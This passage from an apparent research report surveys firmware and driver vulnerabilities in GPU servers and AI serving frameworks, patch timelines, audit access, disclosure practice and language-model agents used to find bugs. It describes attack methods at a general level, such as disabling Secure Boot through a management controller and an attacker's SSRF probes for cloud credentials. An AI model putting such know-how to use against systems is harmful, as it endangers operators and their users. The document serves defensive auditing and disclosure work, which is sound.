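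NVIDIA's team also used the BMC to take control of the server. They opened a command shell on the host through the remote console, without a host password. They turned off Secure Boot, which checks the host's start-up software, by changing stored settings. Secure Boot offers little protection if the BMC can disable it. AMI fixed the flaws, which were in firmware that many other companies use.

Auditors can also test unpacked code automatically. Binarly (2026) fuzzed the image parsers in the firmware that starts a computer's main processor and found crashes within seconds. For larger components, auditors can run the extracted software in QEMU, a program that imitates another computer's hardware. Moore started six complete BMC images this way and found two login bypasses without a physical server.

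Decompiled code can still mislead auditors. Moore's project, which used language models to read much of the code, raised 620 leads but ended with 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them rated critical or high. One rejected lead concerned web session numbers that seemed predictable until Moore found they came from the chip's hardware random-number generator. Of five rejected leads Moore lists, three had reached a draft advisory and two had already gone to a vendor.

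Moore tested findings on nine physical servers from two vendors, but the 123 findings cover 31 vendors, so many rest on code, emulation or scans. Most require a valid login. Moore estimated that the few that don't raised the share of internet-facing management devices that attackers could exploit without a password from 2% to 23%. In a sample of internal company networks, the share rose from 8% to 29%. The internet total includes decoy machines, which made up 22% of the hosts that answered the scan, so the rate among real devices is higher.

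### Firmware flaws in NVIDIA's DGX and HGX systems

NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs, and some of its newer systems add a second controller, the HGX Management Controller. Vulners' *PT-2025-38286* describes a 2025 flaw in this controller on GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. An attacker needs administrative access to the BMC to exploit it, so leaving the BMC unpatched also makes the second controller easier to reach.

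The firmware flaws published in 2026 mostly affect the DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work. In August, NVIDIA disclosed an out-of-bounds write in its system firmware, with a severity score of 8.2, that a privileged attacker could use to run code (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-47626*, 2026). *NVIDIA Security Updates Fix UFM and DGX Spark Flaws* (Son, 2026) reports two more flaws in the same batch with the same score. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24225* describes an out-of-bounds read in a separate firmware component, with a score of 6.

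These flaws are less urgent than a remote login bypass on a shared server because the attacker must already have high privileges. But malicious code installed in system firmware can be harder to detect and remove than malware in the operating system.

Owners have to update this firmware as well as the operating system. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists DGX Spark versions before 1.110.13 as affected. NVIDIA does not automatically repost its security bulletins in the forum where Spark owners ask for help. In a thread there, *Security Bulletin* (2026), one user said they found a notice from May by chance while looking through the support options.

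## New releases and how long an audit stays valid

An audit's result holds for one version of a component in one configuration, and both keep changing. NVIDIA, the server's maker and the serving framework's developers all release updates on their own schedules. An NVIDIA driver package contains the GSP's main firmware, so a single update can make the audits of both the driver and the firmware out of date.

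An audit result can also become outdated even if the audited code hasn't changed. When NVIDIA's driver began enabling Heterogeneous Memory Management by default, memory errors in existing GPU code became a danger to the host program. An audit also loses value when someone finds a flaw it missed.

### The pace of releases

Triton numbers its releases by year and month. VPNCentral's *Critical NVIDIA flaws hit Apex, Triton, NeMo, and Megatron-LM* (2026) reports that version 26.01 fixed three flaws NVIDIA announced on 24 March. NVIDIA's May *Security Bulletin* for Triton told operators to install 26.03. In August, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) warned that versions before 26.05 were vulnerable. Its *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) extended the warning to 26.06 on 8 September. An operator who installed 26.05 on 18 August therefore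 had a server with known flaws again three weeks later. From March to September, NVIDIA announced Triton flaws about every eight weeks.

Frequent releases do not remove old mistakes by themselves. The vulnerable video decoder stayed in vLLM from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, through six minor version changes.

NVIDIA maintains several driver branches at once, each a separate line of versions with its own fixes. On Linux, the first number identifies the branch, so driver 580.95.05 belongs to R580. For the flaws announced in October 2025, heise online listed corrected Linux drivers in R535, R570 and R580. In May 2026, ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性* (2026) listed corrected Linux drivers for data-centre cards in R535, R580 and R595. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) included Linux driver 615.71.09 among the September 2026 fixes. NVIDIA named at least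 seven different Linux drivers as corrected versions in less than a year.

An operator with five GPU models could be running any of those seven drivers with any of the three Triton releases named as fixes between March and August, which gives 5 × 7 × 3 = 105 combinations. This excludes the container toolkit, the BMC, the settings and every release in between.

Most combinations of firmware, driver and runtime versions do not need their own audit. Triton's stack overflow happened before a request reached the GPU, so the driver version made no difference. Other results depend on several layers. GPUBreach's takeover of the host, for example, required a particular kind of memory chip, ECC switched off and a driver that trusted the GPU's messages. An auditor who reports such a result has to name all of these conditions, because a change in any of them can reverse the result.

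### Counting the flaws in driver bulletins

NVIDIA announces flaws in its GPU drivers in bulletins a few times a year, but copies and news reports disagree about how many flaws each bulletin contains. One online copy of NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* for October 2025 lists six. The security company ZeroPath names three others from the same bulletin, so the true count is at least nine. For January 2026, one copy lists two flaws and a more complete *Security Bulletin* entry lists five.

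TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported 14 fixes in May, but Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) lists 15. ASCII.jp lists 13 flaws and a copy of the May *Security Bulletin* adds two more, which supports the higher number. Security NEXT counted 114 flaws on 30 September.

CERT-Bund's *WID-SEC-2025-1638* (2025), a German government record, dates the bulletin before these four to 24 July 2025, so their rates can be compared.

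| Bulletin | CVEs | Days since the previous bulletin | CVEs per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | At least 9 | 77 | At least 3.5 |
| 28 January 2026 | 5 | 111 | 1.4 |
| 18 May 2026 | 15 | 110 | 4.1 |
| 30 September 2026 | 114 | 135 | 25.3 |

Of September's 114 flaws, 98 were in the driver and 16 were in the virtual GPU software. Security NEXT reported that some of the 98 were in firmware. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan eski ekran kartlarına kritik güncelleme* lists one critical flaw, 76 high and 37 medium in total. The driver had 63 high and 35 medium flaws, which leaves one critical, 13 high and two medium in the virtual GPU software.

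The longer wait before September's bulletin explains little of the jump, since the monthly rate rose about sixfold. Mistakes in new code could explain more of it, because NVIDIA opened several driver branches in 2026. But the September update also covered the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, which no longer receive regular drivers. Their Windows fix, version 582.78, belongs to the R580 branch, so at least some of the flaws were in older code. HardverFokusz.hu attributes all 114 flaws to the software for these old cards. DonanımHaber more plausibly gives 114 as the total across NVIDIA's GPU software, so the number of flaws in older code is unknown.

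NVIDIA might instead have changed what it reports. If it had started to publish minor flaws that it used to fix silently, the share of flaws rated high should have fallen. That share was 62% (8 of 13) in ASCII.jp's list for May and 64% (63 of 98) for the driver in September. The May sample is small, but there is no sign that NVIDIA lowered its threshold for reporting. NVIDIA could also have begun to assign several CVEs where it once assigned one, which the severity ratings would not show.

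More searching is the best-supported explanation for the rise from five flaws in January to 15 in May. NVIDIA's published credits name outside researchers for four of the January flaws and seven of the May ones, so the number without a named outside finder rose from one to eight. That would fit a growing search inside the company, although some outsiders may have reported anonymously. The credits also show that one person or team can account for many of the flaws in a bulletin. They list 26 consecutive CVEs from 2021 under Frédéric Perriot, an engineer at Apple, and 14 consecutive ones from 2025 under NVIDIA's own offensive security team. An automated search engine called Atuin is listed among the finders of another flaw.

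Other companies published large batches of flaws and fixes in the same autumn. Headlines beside Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) report 655 fixes from Oracle and nearly 800 flaws in Dell's network operating system. Without earlier counts for the same products, these figures are weak evidence of a general rise. The article covers an NVIDIA bulletin of 24 November that listed only 10 flaws for Jetson and IGX, its computers for robots and industrial machines.

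If more searching is the main cause, many of the 114 flaws were already in the drivers that operators were running in the summer, and even a careful audit from that period could have missed most of them. The number of flaws researchers later find in a component is therefore a useful measure of how much confidence an old clean audit deserves.

### Why operators update late

A driver update interrupts work. In its notice on the May flaws, OSG (2026) warned sites with shared GPUs that some updates might require restarting GPU programs or rebooting machines. Before updating, an operator who serves a model has to move its users to another server, which takes spare GPUs.

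New releases also bring new faults. On 4 November 2026, NVIDIA released version 621.14 of its Windows driver for gaming cards. One user then measured about 3 GB of writes an hour to the disk of an idle computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce driver bug reportedly hammers SSDs*. Another estimated up to 30 GB an hour with version 621.24, released on 12 November. Users found that going back to version 621.01 was the best workaround.

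NVIDIA released a hotfix driver on 20 November, its third release in 17 days. *NVIDIA GeForce Hotfix Driver 621.35 Addresses Bug Causing Excessive SSD Writes* (2026) describes it as an optional test version without Microsoft's certification. The article also warns that returning to 621.01 could bring back a fault that caused black screens on some cards. Operators of AI servers use different drivers but face a similar choice. If they go back to an older version to escape a fault, they also restore any security flaws the newer version fixed.

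Many companies wait for the maker of their computers or main software to approve a driver. Dassault Systèmes, which sells engineering design software, published its notice on the July 2025 driver 41 days after NVIDIA's bulletin and described the driver only as compatible (*July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities*, 2025). For the January 2026 flaws, it gave full certification after 13 days (*January 2026*, 2026). Dell's *DSA-2026-015* (2026) dates the corrected driver for one Alienware laptop to 12 March, 43 days after the January bulletin.

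Suppliers differed in how quickly they published notices about the July 2025 flaws. CERT-Bund records one from Dell a day after NVIDIA's bulletin and one from Lenovo after 20 days. Most of these dates concern laptops and design workstations, so the delays for AI servers may be different.

Driver branches also stop receiving fixes eventually. R570 received a corrected Linux driver in October 2025, but ASCII.jp lists none for data-centre cards in that branch in May 2026. The owner then has to change branches to get the fix, which also brings in new features and makes more of an earlier audit out of date. Old GPUs can stay on their branch for longer, because NVIDIA plans security updates for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations through 2028, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026).

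A question on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, involves several of these problems. A supplier had installed NVIDIA GPUs in Dell servers for a financial company, on a network with no outside connection. Staff have to carry each update in offline and pass it through change control. The supplier had no enterprise support licence from NVIDIA, and Dell had told it to ask NVIDIA directly.

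The supplier wanted to know which servers needed the May fixes. The post lists five driver versions from three branches, on what appear to be 11 servers with 55 GPUs. Comparing these versions with ASCII.jp's list answers most of the question.

| Installed driver | Servers | Corrected version in the same branch | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580.173.02 | 3 (A100, L40S, H100) | 580.159.03 | None for these flaws |
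| 580.65.06 | 3 (L4) | 580.159.03 | Update |
| 535.261.03 | 3 (A100) | 535.309.01 | Update |
| 535.129.03 | 1 (L40S) | 535.309.01 | Update |
| 575.57.08 | 1 (H100 NVL) | None listed | Probably change branch |

Eight of the 11 servers needed work. Seven of those eight ran drivers older than the ones NVIDIA had released in October 2025, so they were at least seven months behind. The eighth used R575, for which heise online listed no October fix either. After the September bulletin, the operator had to repeat the comparison for all 11.

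The supplier also asked whether an update was mandatory, since CVE-2026-24187 requires local access and the network is closed. TechRadar gives that flaw a score of 8.8, while Cybersecurity Help rates every flaw in the May bulletin as low. Isolation makes it much harder for an outsider to start a program on one of these servers. It offers less protection against an employee with an ordinary account, or against malicious code in a container image or model package that staff bring in. The risk is small if one trusted team uses the machines, and larger if several departments run their own code on them.

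### The time until an attack

LMDeploy, a serving framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, fetched image links from chat requests without checking whether they led to internal addresses. SGLang had a similar flaw. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attempt to exploit LMDeploy's flaw came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw's publication. Sysdig recorded the attempt at 03:35 UTC on 22 April 2026 on its own honeypot, a decoy server running the vulnerable version.

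The figure depends on which publication it is counted from. Sysdig counted from 15:04 on 21 April, when the advisory appeared in GitHub's main listing. LMDeploy had published it in its own repository on 18 April, more than 84 hours before the attempt, and NVD had created its record about 30 hours before the attempt. Sysdig excluded the repository's notice because such notices are hard to find without monitoring each project, but an attacker already watching LMDeploy would have had three and a half days to prepare.

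The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. They tried to reach the service that gives out cloud credentials, looked for databases on the internal network, and tried a command that disconnects servers from each other. Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time, but the advisory listed the file, the parameter and the missing check. Sysdig concluded that these details were enough to build an attack and argued that language models make this easier. Its record does not show whether this attacker used a language model.

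One attempt against one company's decoy is weak evidence of typical delays. Attackers could have reached real servers earlier without Sysdig noticing, and other flaws may attract no attack for months. Sysdig also sells products that detect such attacks. Still, the case shows that a monthly update cycle can leave a public model server exposed for weeks after attackers know how to exploit it.

Operators usually have more time to patch driver flaws, except where customers run their own programs. heise online knew of no attacks on the October 2025 driver flaws when it reported on them. OSG told sites to first update shared GPU machines and those running outsiders' code. Sysdig recommends that operators who cannot immediately install the LMDeploy fix, version 0.12.3, use a proxy to remove or rewrite image links before they reach the framework.

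### Keeping an audit current

An audit report stays useful for longer if it names exactly what it covers. For open code, auditors can give the commit hash, which identifies one state of the source. For closed code, they can record a hash of the compiled file. The H100's attestation report already gives customers hashes of the GPU's firmware. The audit report also needs to list the settings its conclusions depend on, such as ECC, the IOMMU and the optional features in use.

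A hash shows whether the audited file is still in place, but not how much a new version differs from it. An operator who sees a new hash after an update knows that the audit no longer strictly applies. If the code is open, someone can read the changes and decide whether they matter. The GSP's firmware is closed, so the operator must either trust the new version or repeat the black-box tests.

Regression tests preserve part of an audit's result. After fixing a flaw, developers write a test that recreates the faulty condition and run it on every later version, as NVIDIA did for Triton after Trail of Bits reported a stack overflow. Such a test can catch the same flaw if it returns, but a narrow test can pass while a close variant of the attack still works. Supermicro's repaired signature check would have rejected the original malicious firmware image, yet Binarly got past it with a different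 layout, so a better test would have tried many layouts.

Outsiders can run regression tests on closed software too, but they have to know what triggers the flaw, and NVIDIA's short notices on its drivers seldom give enough detail. A test run without a sanitizer can also pass even if the repaired driver can still write past the end of a buffer. Publishing a working test also gives attackers a starting point.

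Fuzzing campaigns are easier to repeat than manual reviews because most of the work is preparation. The material Moneta and StepStone need, apart from Moneta's snapshots, stays usable until NVIDIA changes the interfaces it covers. An operator with the hardware and, for Moneta, the source code could run either tool on every driver before installing it.

Reviewing only the changes made since the last audited version takes much less work than a new audit. For closed code, patch diffing is the nearest substitute, but it works less well across branches. A customer moving from R535 to R580 would find the security fixes mixed with all the features NVIDIA had added between them.

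Reviewing only recent changes also carries forward whatever the first audit missed, and would not have caught Triton's years-old stack overflow bug. It can also miss problems caused by changes in other software. PyTorch decided which network addresses vLLM's cache-passing component listened on, so the component could have become exposed even if vLLM's developers had left it untouched. A review of changes therefore has to include the underlying libraries and the default settings, and after several updates the auditor should review the whole component again.

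A component inventory helps an operator learn which past audit results still apply. It is usually a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. When a project announces a flaw, the operator can search the list instead of inspecting every server. Sysdig recommends such an inventory for model-serving software, which it says companies often install outside their normal security review. The supplier's forum post was a simple inventory, and it was enough to identify which of the 11 servers needed the May driver. It did not list the container toolkit or the serving framework, so the operator could not have used it to find servers affected by a Triton flaw.

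An inventory is more useful if it lists the components bundled inside other packages, such as the copy of FFmpeg hidden in one of vLLM's packages. Even a complete list does not show whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable code. With closed software, the customer also depends on the supplier to name the libraries compiled into each file. An inventory could give the version and hash of the GSP's firmware, but the operator would have to wait for NVIDIA's next bulletin to learn whether that version contains a known flaw.

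## Who audits, what they may see and how flaws are disclosed

An operator who waits for NVIDIA's next security bulletin depends on someone having found and reported the flaw. Vendors' employees, academics, security companies and private individuals all look for flaws, but some can read far more of the code than others.

### Who finds NVIDIA's flaws

NVIDIA publishes a page that credits finders beside the CVEs they reported, across all its products. A copy from 30 August 2026 lists 267 different CVEs with 2025 or 2026 numbers. The table groups them by the employer or programme named beside each finder and counts each CVE once.

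| Finder | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People with no employer named | 144 | 54% |
| Security firms | 33 | 12% |
| Cloud, AI and other companies | 29 | 11% |
| Trend's Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors | 23 | 9% |
| NVIDIA's own teams | 20 | 7% |
| Universities | 15 | 6% |
| NATO's Cyber Security Centre | 3 | 1% |

Navtej Kathuria, Dan Aridor and Faisal Tameesh account for much of the first row. Together they found 41 of the 267 flaws, some jointly with others, which is more than all the security firms combined. Tameesh's findings include the 2026 time-of-check flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit.

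The page names no employer for some researchers who had one, including Sam Lovejoy and Valentina Palmiotti, who reported their driver bugs from IBM, and Michael Katchinskiy of Lava. The rows also overlap. Two Wiz researchers found the 2025 toolkit flaw that could be exploited with only a three-line build file, but it counts under ZDI because they submitted it there. Tencent's laboratories account for 14 of the 29 flaws credited to companies, almost as many as all the universities combined.

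The figure of 15 for universities understates their contribution. The University of Toronto group behind the three Rowhammer attacks does not appear among the 2025 and 2026 credits, and GPUThor has no CVE. Counting CVEs gives more weight to mistakes that a vendor can fix with one update than to weaknesses in the hardware.

The page's largest gap is in flaws that NVIDIA finds and fixes itself. NVIDIA's cuFuzz researchers, Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, reported dozens of bugs in CUDA programs and libraries, yet the page names neither of them. The 7% credited to NVIDIA is therefore a minimum, and the page does not show that outsiders find most of its flaws.

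A list of credited names would leave out much of the auditing that AMD describes in its notices. AMD (2026) credited the discovery of a group of flaws in its server processors to audits "performed internally and by third parties". Its May notice on GPUs and data-centre accelerators also mentions audits and outside reports.

The credits page also omits each flaw's product and severity, so a minor flaw in a development tool counts as much as one that lets an attacker take over the host. The copy predates the September bulletin, which lists 114 flaws, equal to more than 40% of the table's total.

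### What an auditor can read

Outsiders work with three main levels of access.

| Access | Published example | What it made possible | What remained hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled files only | LevelBlue on NVIDIA's Windows driver | Identifying 19 likely fixes by comparing two builds | Which CVE each fix belonged to |
| Part of the source | Quarkslab on NVIDIA's Linux driver | Tracing a crash to its cause and checking the repair | GPU firmware and the user-mode driver |
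| Full source under a confidentiality agreement | Reviews commissioned by a device's maker | Reading the firmware along with its design documents | Most findings, from everyone except the maker |

Access to part of the source code can also help auditors study the closed parts. Lin and colleagues changed NVIDIA's open driver to record where the GPU's page tables were in memory. GPUBreach depended on this information, which NVIDIA had not documented. Gu and colleagues used the open modules in a similar way to study the H100's firmware.

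Licences also restrict access, as Zou and colleagues found with CUDA's libraries. NVIDIA's security team is an outsider when it audits other companies' code, and it had no source code for its audit of AMI's management firmware.

Some flaws are much easier to find with the full source code. A reviewer can find a missing check in the firmware without triggering it, and can compare the code with its intended design. But access to the source does not guarantee a thorough audit. One of Triton's stack overflows went unreported for at least five years, even though anyone could read the source during that time.

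### Firmware reviews under S.A.F.E.

Large cloud providers have long been able to demand more access than ordinary customers. In an account published by IOActive (2023), the former chief security officer of Microsoft's cloud and AI security group recalled that Azure bought a device only after its firmware had received a clean security report. Google and other providers made similar demands of the same manufacturers. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2023), reports that each provider usually kept its results to itself, so manufacturers went through repeated audits and smaller customers learned nothing from them.

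Microsoft and Google set up the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.) in 2023 with the Open Compute Project, a community of data-centre operators and hardware makers that shares designs. A manufacturer hires an approved reviewer to examine a device's firmware once on behalf of all customers. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists as a goal reducing the "competitive objections" that stop manufacturers from sharing source code.

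Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the reviewer's side. The reviewer first checks or writes a threat model, a statement of who might attack the device and how. The manufacturer supplies design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The reviewer then works through one or more scopes, each of which includes the one before it:

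- Scope 1 covers flaws in the device's firmware and includes a review of the source code.
- Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components, such as a main processor and a security processor.
- Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply at the moment it checks a signature.

In one Scope 2 review, Kondziela and colleagues found that the boundary between a device's main system and its new protected environment was unclear enough that one could attack the other. At every scope, the manufacturer receives a detailed private report rather than a pass or fail grade. It decides which flaws to fix and can ask the reviewer to test the device again.

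The public result is a short, machine-readable report. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, the reviewer signs it, identifies the firmware by its hash and scores each finding with CVSS. The report leaves out the names of functions and modules.

A customer whose device attested to the same hash would know that an outside reviewer had read that exact version and which findings were still open. Intel planned an October 2023 demonstration that combined review with attestation.

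Announcements by manufacturers, reviewers and Microsoft name the following products.

| Product | What it is | Report or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct MI300X | Data-centre GPU | Prototype report, 2023 |
| Caliptra | Open-source root of trust for chips | 2023 |
| SK hynix PE9010 | Solid-state drive | 2023 |
| AMI Aptio Community Edition | Server start-up firmware | October 2024 |
| AMI MegaRAC Community Edition | Firmware for management controllers | December 2024 |
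| Another SK hynix drive | Solid-state drive | October 2025 |
| Virtium StorFly-HS | Solid-state drive for starting servers | March 2026 |

Only one of these, AMD's MI300X, is an accelerator, and Bryankel describes AMD's report on it as a prototype. None of the announcements concerns an NVIDIA GPU, although NVIDIA helped to found Caliptra. The MI300X report covers only the firmware current at the time, and AMD has since disclosed flaws in Instinct firmware. For most people who serve models on rented GPUs, S.A.F.E. is therefore more likely to provide evidence about the server's storage or start-up code than about the GPU.

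AMI (2025) calls itself the first independent firmware vendor with S.A.F.E. approval, but that approval is based on reviews of its open-source Community Editions. A server owner who sees MegaRAC on the list therefore cannot assume that the review covered the build on their own management controller. Virtium calls its drive "formally certified", but under the process Kondziela and colleagues describe, approval means only that a review took place.

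Since January 2026 the reviews have also had requirements to check. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that a companion document, S.O.L.I.D., requires devices to reject older firmware and to let a root of trust measure the firmware for attestation. Accelerators must also meet a section on system memory that calls for hardware encryption. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, so the reviewer of a GPU with that design might need to explain why it is secure without encryption, which S.O.L.I.D. permits.

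NCC Group, where Kondziela and colleagues work, found 26 vulnerabilities in its published review of Caliptra, a root of trust, and Caliptra's developers addressed them before the report came out. A close review can find this many flaws even in a small security component written by specialists. The GSP's firmware does far more than a root of trust, but there is no comparable public count of its vulnerabilities.

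Under S.A.F.E., the manufacturer chooses the reviewer and decides whether to publish the report. A missing report could mean that no review took place, that the manufacturer is still fixing flaws, or that it disliked the result. The reviewers are not fully independent either. IOActive helped write the requirements that every reviewer must meet, and according to the Open Compute Project's launch announcement, reviewers first assess themselves against the criteria, then the project's leaders examine the application. A reviewer does have one check on the manufacturer, since it can refuse to issue the short report if it did not receive enough information.

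Microsoft can require security audits of one kind of code, the UEFI programs that it signs for other companies so that computers will accept them. UEFI is a standard for firmware that runs before the operating system on modern servers. *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* (Pratishtha, 2025) announced that submitters must have an independent security audit every year from October 2025. IOActive says this means at least a Scope 1 review. The rule covers option ROMs, which are small start-up programs stored on add-in cards, so it could apply to the one on a graphics card. It does not apply to the GSP's main firmware, which the driver loads later.

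For later releases, a reviewer examines only the changes and their side effects. IOActive, which sells these reviews, forecasts that this will take 75 to 90% less code review than the first assessment. From January 2027, reviewers must supplement their work with AI tools.

### Rewards for finding flaws

ZDI also runs Pwn2Own, a contest that pays people for demonstrating attacks on products the organisers choose. The Berlin event in May 2025 was the first with an AI category, and Wiz won 30,000 dollars there for its escape from the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Google awarded 600 dollars for GPUBreach, an attack that took over a host even with the IOMMU on.

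The two sums are not directly comparable, because Google rents out GPUs but did not make the card or the driver, and a contest sets its prizes in advance to attract entrants. Still, a researcher choosing a project can see that a working escape from a listed product pays far more than months of work on graphics memory. Contests also draw attention to the products they list, and an unlisted component, such as a management controller's login program, may be ignored.

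Nine of the 23 flaws credited to ZDI have 2026 numbers. NVIDIA's page does not separate Pwn2Own entries from flaws that ZDI bought during the rest of the year, so it does not show how many of the 2026 flaws came from the contest.

Bounty programmes that run all year have their own rules. AMD's lets finders remain anonymous, which is another reason credits undercount outside work. AMD says it cannot authorise research on another company's products. A rented server can combine AMD's GPU with the server maker's firmware and the cloud provider's hypervisor, so AMD's permission alone may not cover a test of the whole machine. University researchers can avoid some of these limits by buying a card, as long as the attack works outside a cloud.

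### Publication with and without a fix

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and agrees with the vendor on a publication date, by which a fix should exist. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass on the report, bring in other affected vendors and publish a notice if nobody responds. CERT/CC published a notice about the SGLang pickle flaws after nobody responded. The details were public for nearly four weeks before CERT/CC recorded a fix, but the notice also let operators know to close the ports.

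Disclosure delays vary with the kind of flaw. The Toronto group published GPUThor 118 days after reporting it to NVIDIA, although no driver update could repair the memory chips. Lin and colleagues published the code for their GPUBreach attack but, to protect customers, did not name the two cloud providers they had found renting out cards with error correction off. Other teams can therefore repeat the attack, but customers of those providers have to check for themselves whether error correction is on.

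Vendors also sometimes disclose flaws before every owner has a fix. SecurityWeek reported that AMD disclosed a crash in its Linux GPU driver after releasing fixes for its server processors and Instinct GPUs in July, but owners of its embedded processors did not get them until October. NVIDIA, by contrast, released its DCGM Exporter fix long before the bulletin.

In September 2026, details of a driver flaw called GreenSection were published before there was a fix. Operators have fewer ways to respond to a driver flaw than to a flaw in a serving framework. A proxy can remove a dangerous link from a chat request, but customers who run GPU programs need access to the driver. Until a fix arrives, operators can stop running outsiders' code on shared machines or accept the risk. Early publication lets them make that choice, but it also informs attackers. Whether it does more good than harm depends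 on whether attackers already know of the flaw, which its finder usually cannot tell.

### Reporting duties in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes some reporting compulsory. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. All three reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

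The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, including components sold separately, wherever the manufacturer is based. This includes GPUs, their firmware and drivers, and server management controllers. The reporting duties also apply to products placed on the market before December 2027, when the rest of the Act takes effect. Community projects that nobody sells are mostly outside the Act, and organisations that support them have lighter duties, so the rules for a serving framework depend on who distributes it and how.

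A report is required only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on someone's system without permission. A laboratory demonstration such as GPUBreach would not qualify, nor would a flaw that NVIDIA found and fixed before anyone used it. The login bypass in AMI's MegaRAC, which CISA listed as exploited in June 2025, would have qualified if the reporting duties had applied then. Reports go to authorities and affected users, so the public may learn little from them.

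The duties that begin in December 2027 would do more to fill the gap in the credits. Once an update is available, manufacturers will have to publish a description of the vulnerabilities it fixes and their severity, whoever found them. They will also need a software bill of materials, but it only has to cover a product's top-level components, so it could omit bundled libraries such as vLLM's video decoder.

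### The argument over secrecy

Manufacturers say they keep firmware source and details of flaws private mainly because competitors could learn how a chip works and attackers could learn how to break it.

The S.A.F.E. programme is evidence that the competitive concern is real, since its founders designed it for manufacturers who would not share code openly. There is less evidence that openness would do them much harm. AMD and NVIDIA both publish driver source, but neither has published an estimate of what rivals gained.

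The danger from attackers is better documented. Someone tried to exploit LMDeploy's image-link flaw soon after a detailed advisory appeared, and a shorter notice would have slowed the attacker. But LMDeploy's source was already public, so the case supports caution in publishing details of new flaws more than keeping code closed.

Researchers reply that vague notices hide little from a capable attacker, who can use patch diffing as LevelBlue did. Vague notices most affect operators deciding what to update and auditors looking for similar mistakes. Outsiders have also caught incomplete fixes, as Binarly did with Supermicro's signature check, but nobody outside NVIDIA can read the GSP's source to look for them.

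These arguments support delaying disclosure while a vendor prepares a fix, but they make a weaker case for secrecy afterwards. Caliptra's developers let anyone read the code, and the findings became public only after the repairs. A manufacturer unwilling to open its source could still publish S.A.F.E. reports. Reports on the H100 could use the firmware hashes that customers already receive through attestation.

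## Review by language models, machine-checked proofs and safer code

Better disclosure helps only with flaws that someone has already found. Language models can find many more, in open code and to some extent in closed code. Mathematical proofs are meant to show that a program is free of one class of flaw, such as out-of-bounds writes. Confinement limits what an attacker can do with the flaws that remain, for instance by moving a GPU driver out of the operating system's kernel.

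### How a language-model auditor works

NVIDIA credits three people and Atuin, Tencent Xuanwu Lab's automated engine for finding vulnerabilities, with finding CVE-2025-33250. The flaw, in NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit for building AI models, could let an attacker run code. NVIDIA does not say how the people and the program divided the work. The same page also thanks an AI agent from Wiz but lists no CVE for it.

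*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in more detail. The auditors are agents, language models that can run tools and act on the results. An agent first lists a program's entry points and any open-source code inside it. It then narrows the search to certain components and types of flaw, reads that code and proposes specific flaws, each with an input or script that should trigger it. It runs the script and, if the flaw doesn't appear, revises or drops the proposal. StepStone used language models only to describe functions for a fuzzer, but here the model also decides where to look and what might be wrong.

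In the Linux kernel, this approach uncovered about 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the bugs have CVEs. One was in code that joins several network connections into one and can send a packet over all of them. The code copied the packet for each connection except the last, which used the original. It identified the last connection from a list that another thread could change. If that thread added a connection midway, two connections could count as last, and the second would use a packet the kernel had already freed. The fixed code counts the connections before it starts.

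The flaw survived from January 2022 to March 2026 despite continuous fuzzing. Triggering it required two threads running quite different code to overlap within a short interval, and the fuzzer's coverage feedback could not guide it towards that overlap before it occurred. The agent connected the two pieces of code and directed syzkaller to concentrate on them. After the crash, it spent several hours, without human help, working out the cause and writing a test to confirm it.

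Another agent found a reversed check in XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems. According to a comment, the code should reuse a buffer if it was large enough, but the code reused it when it was too small. Fuzzers rely on detectors to flag faulty behavior, but a language model can also compare the code with what its author wrote about it.

Closed-source code is harder for agents to review. Bajaj and colleagues gave agents decompiled Windows drivers. The agents' guesses improved when the decompiled code had meaningful names and correct data types. Agents that mistook a pointer to a structure for a plain pointer reported errors that did not exist. The drivers were hard to run in a test environment, so the team used symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and calculates whether any value could trigger the flaw. This removed many false alarms, but most of the remaining proposals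 were wrong, and a person had to sort through them.

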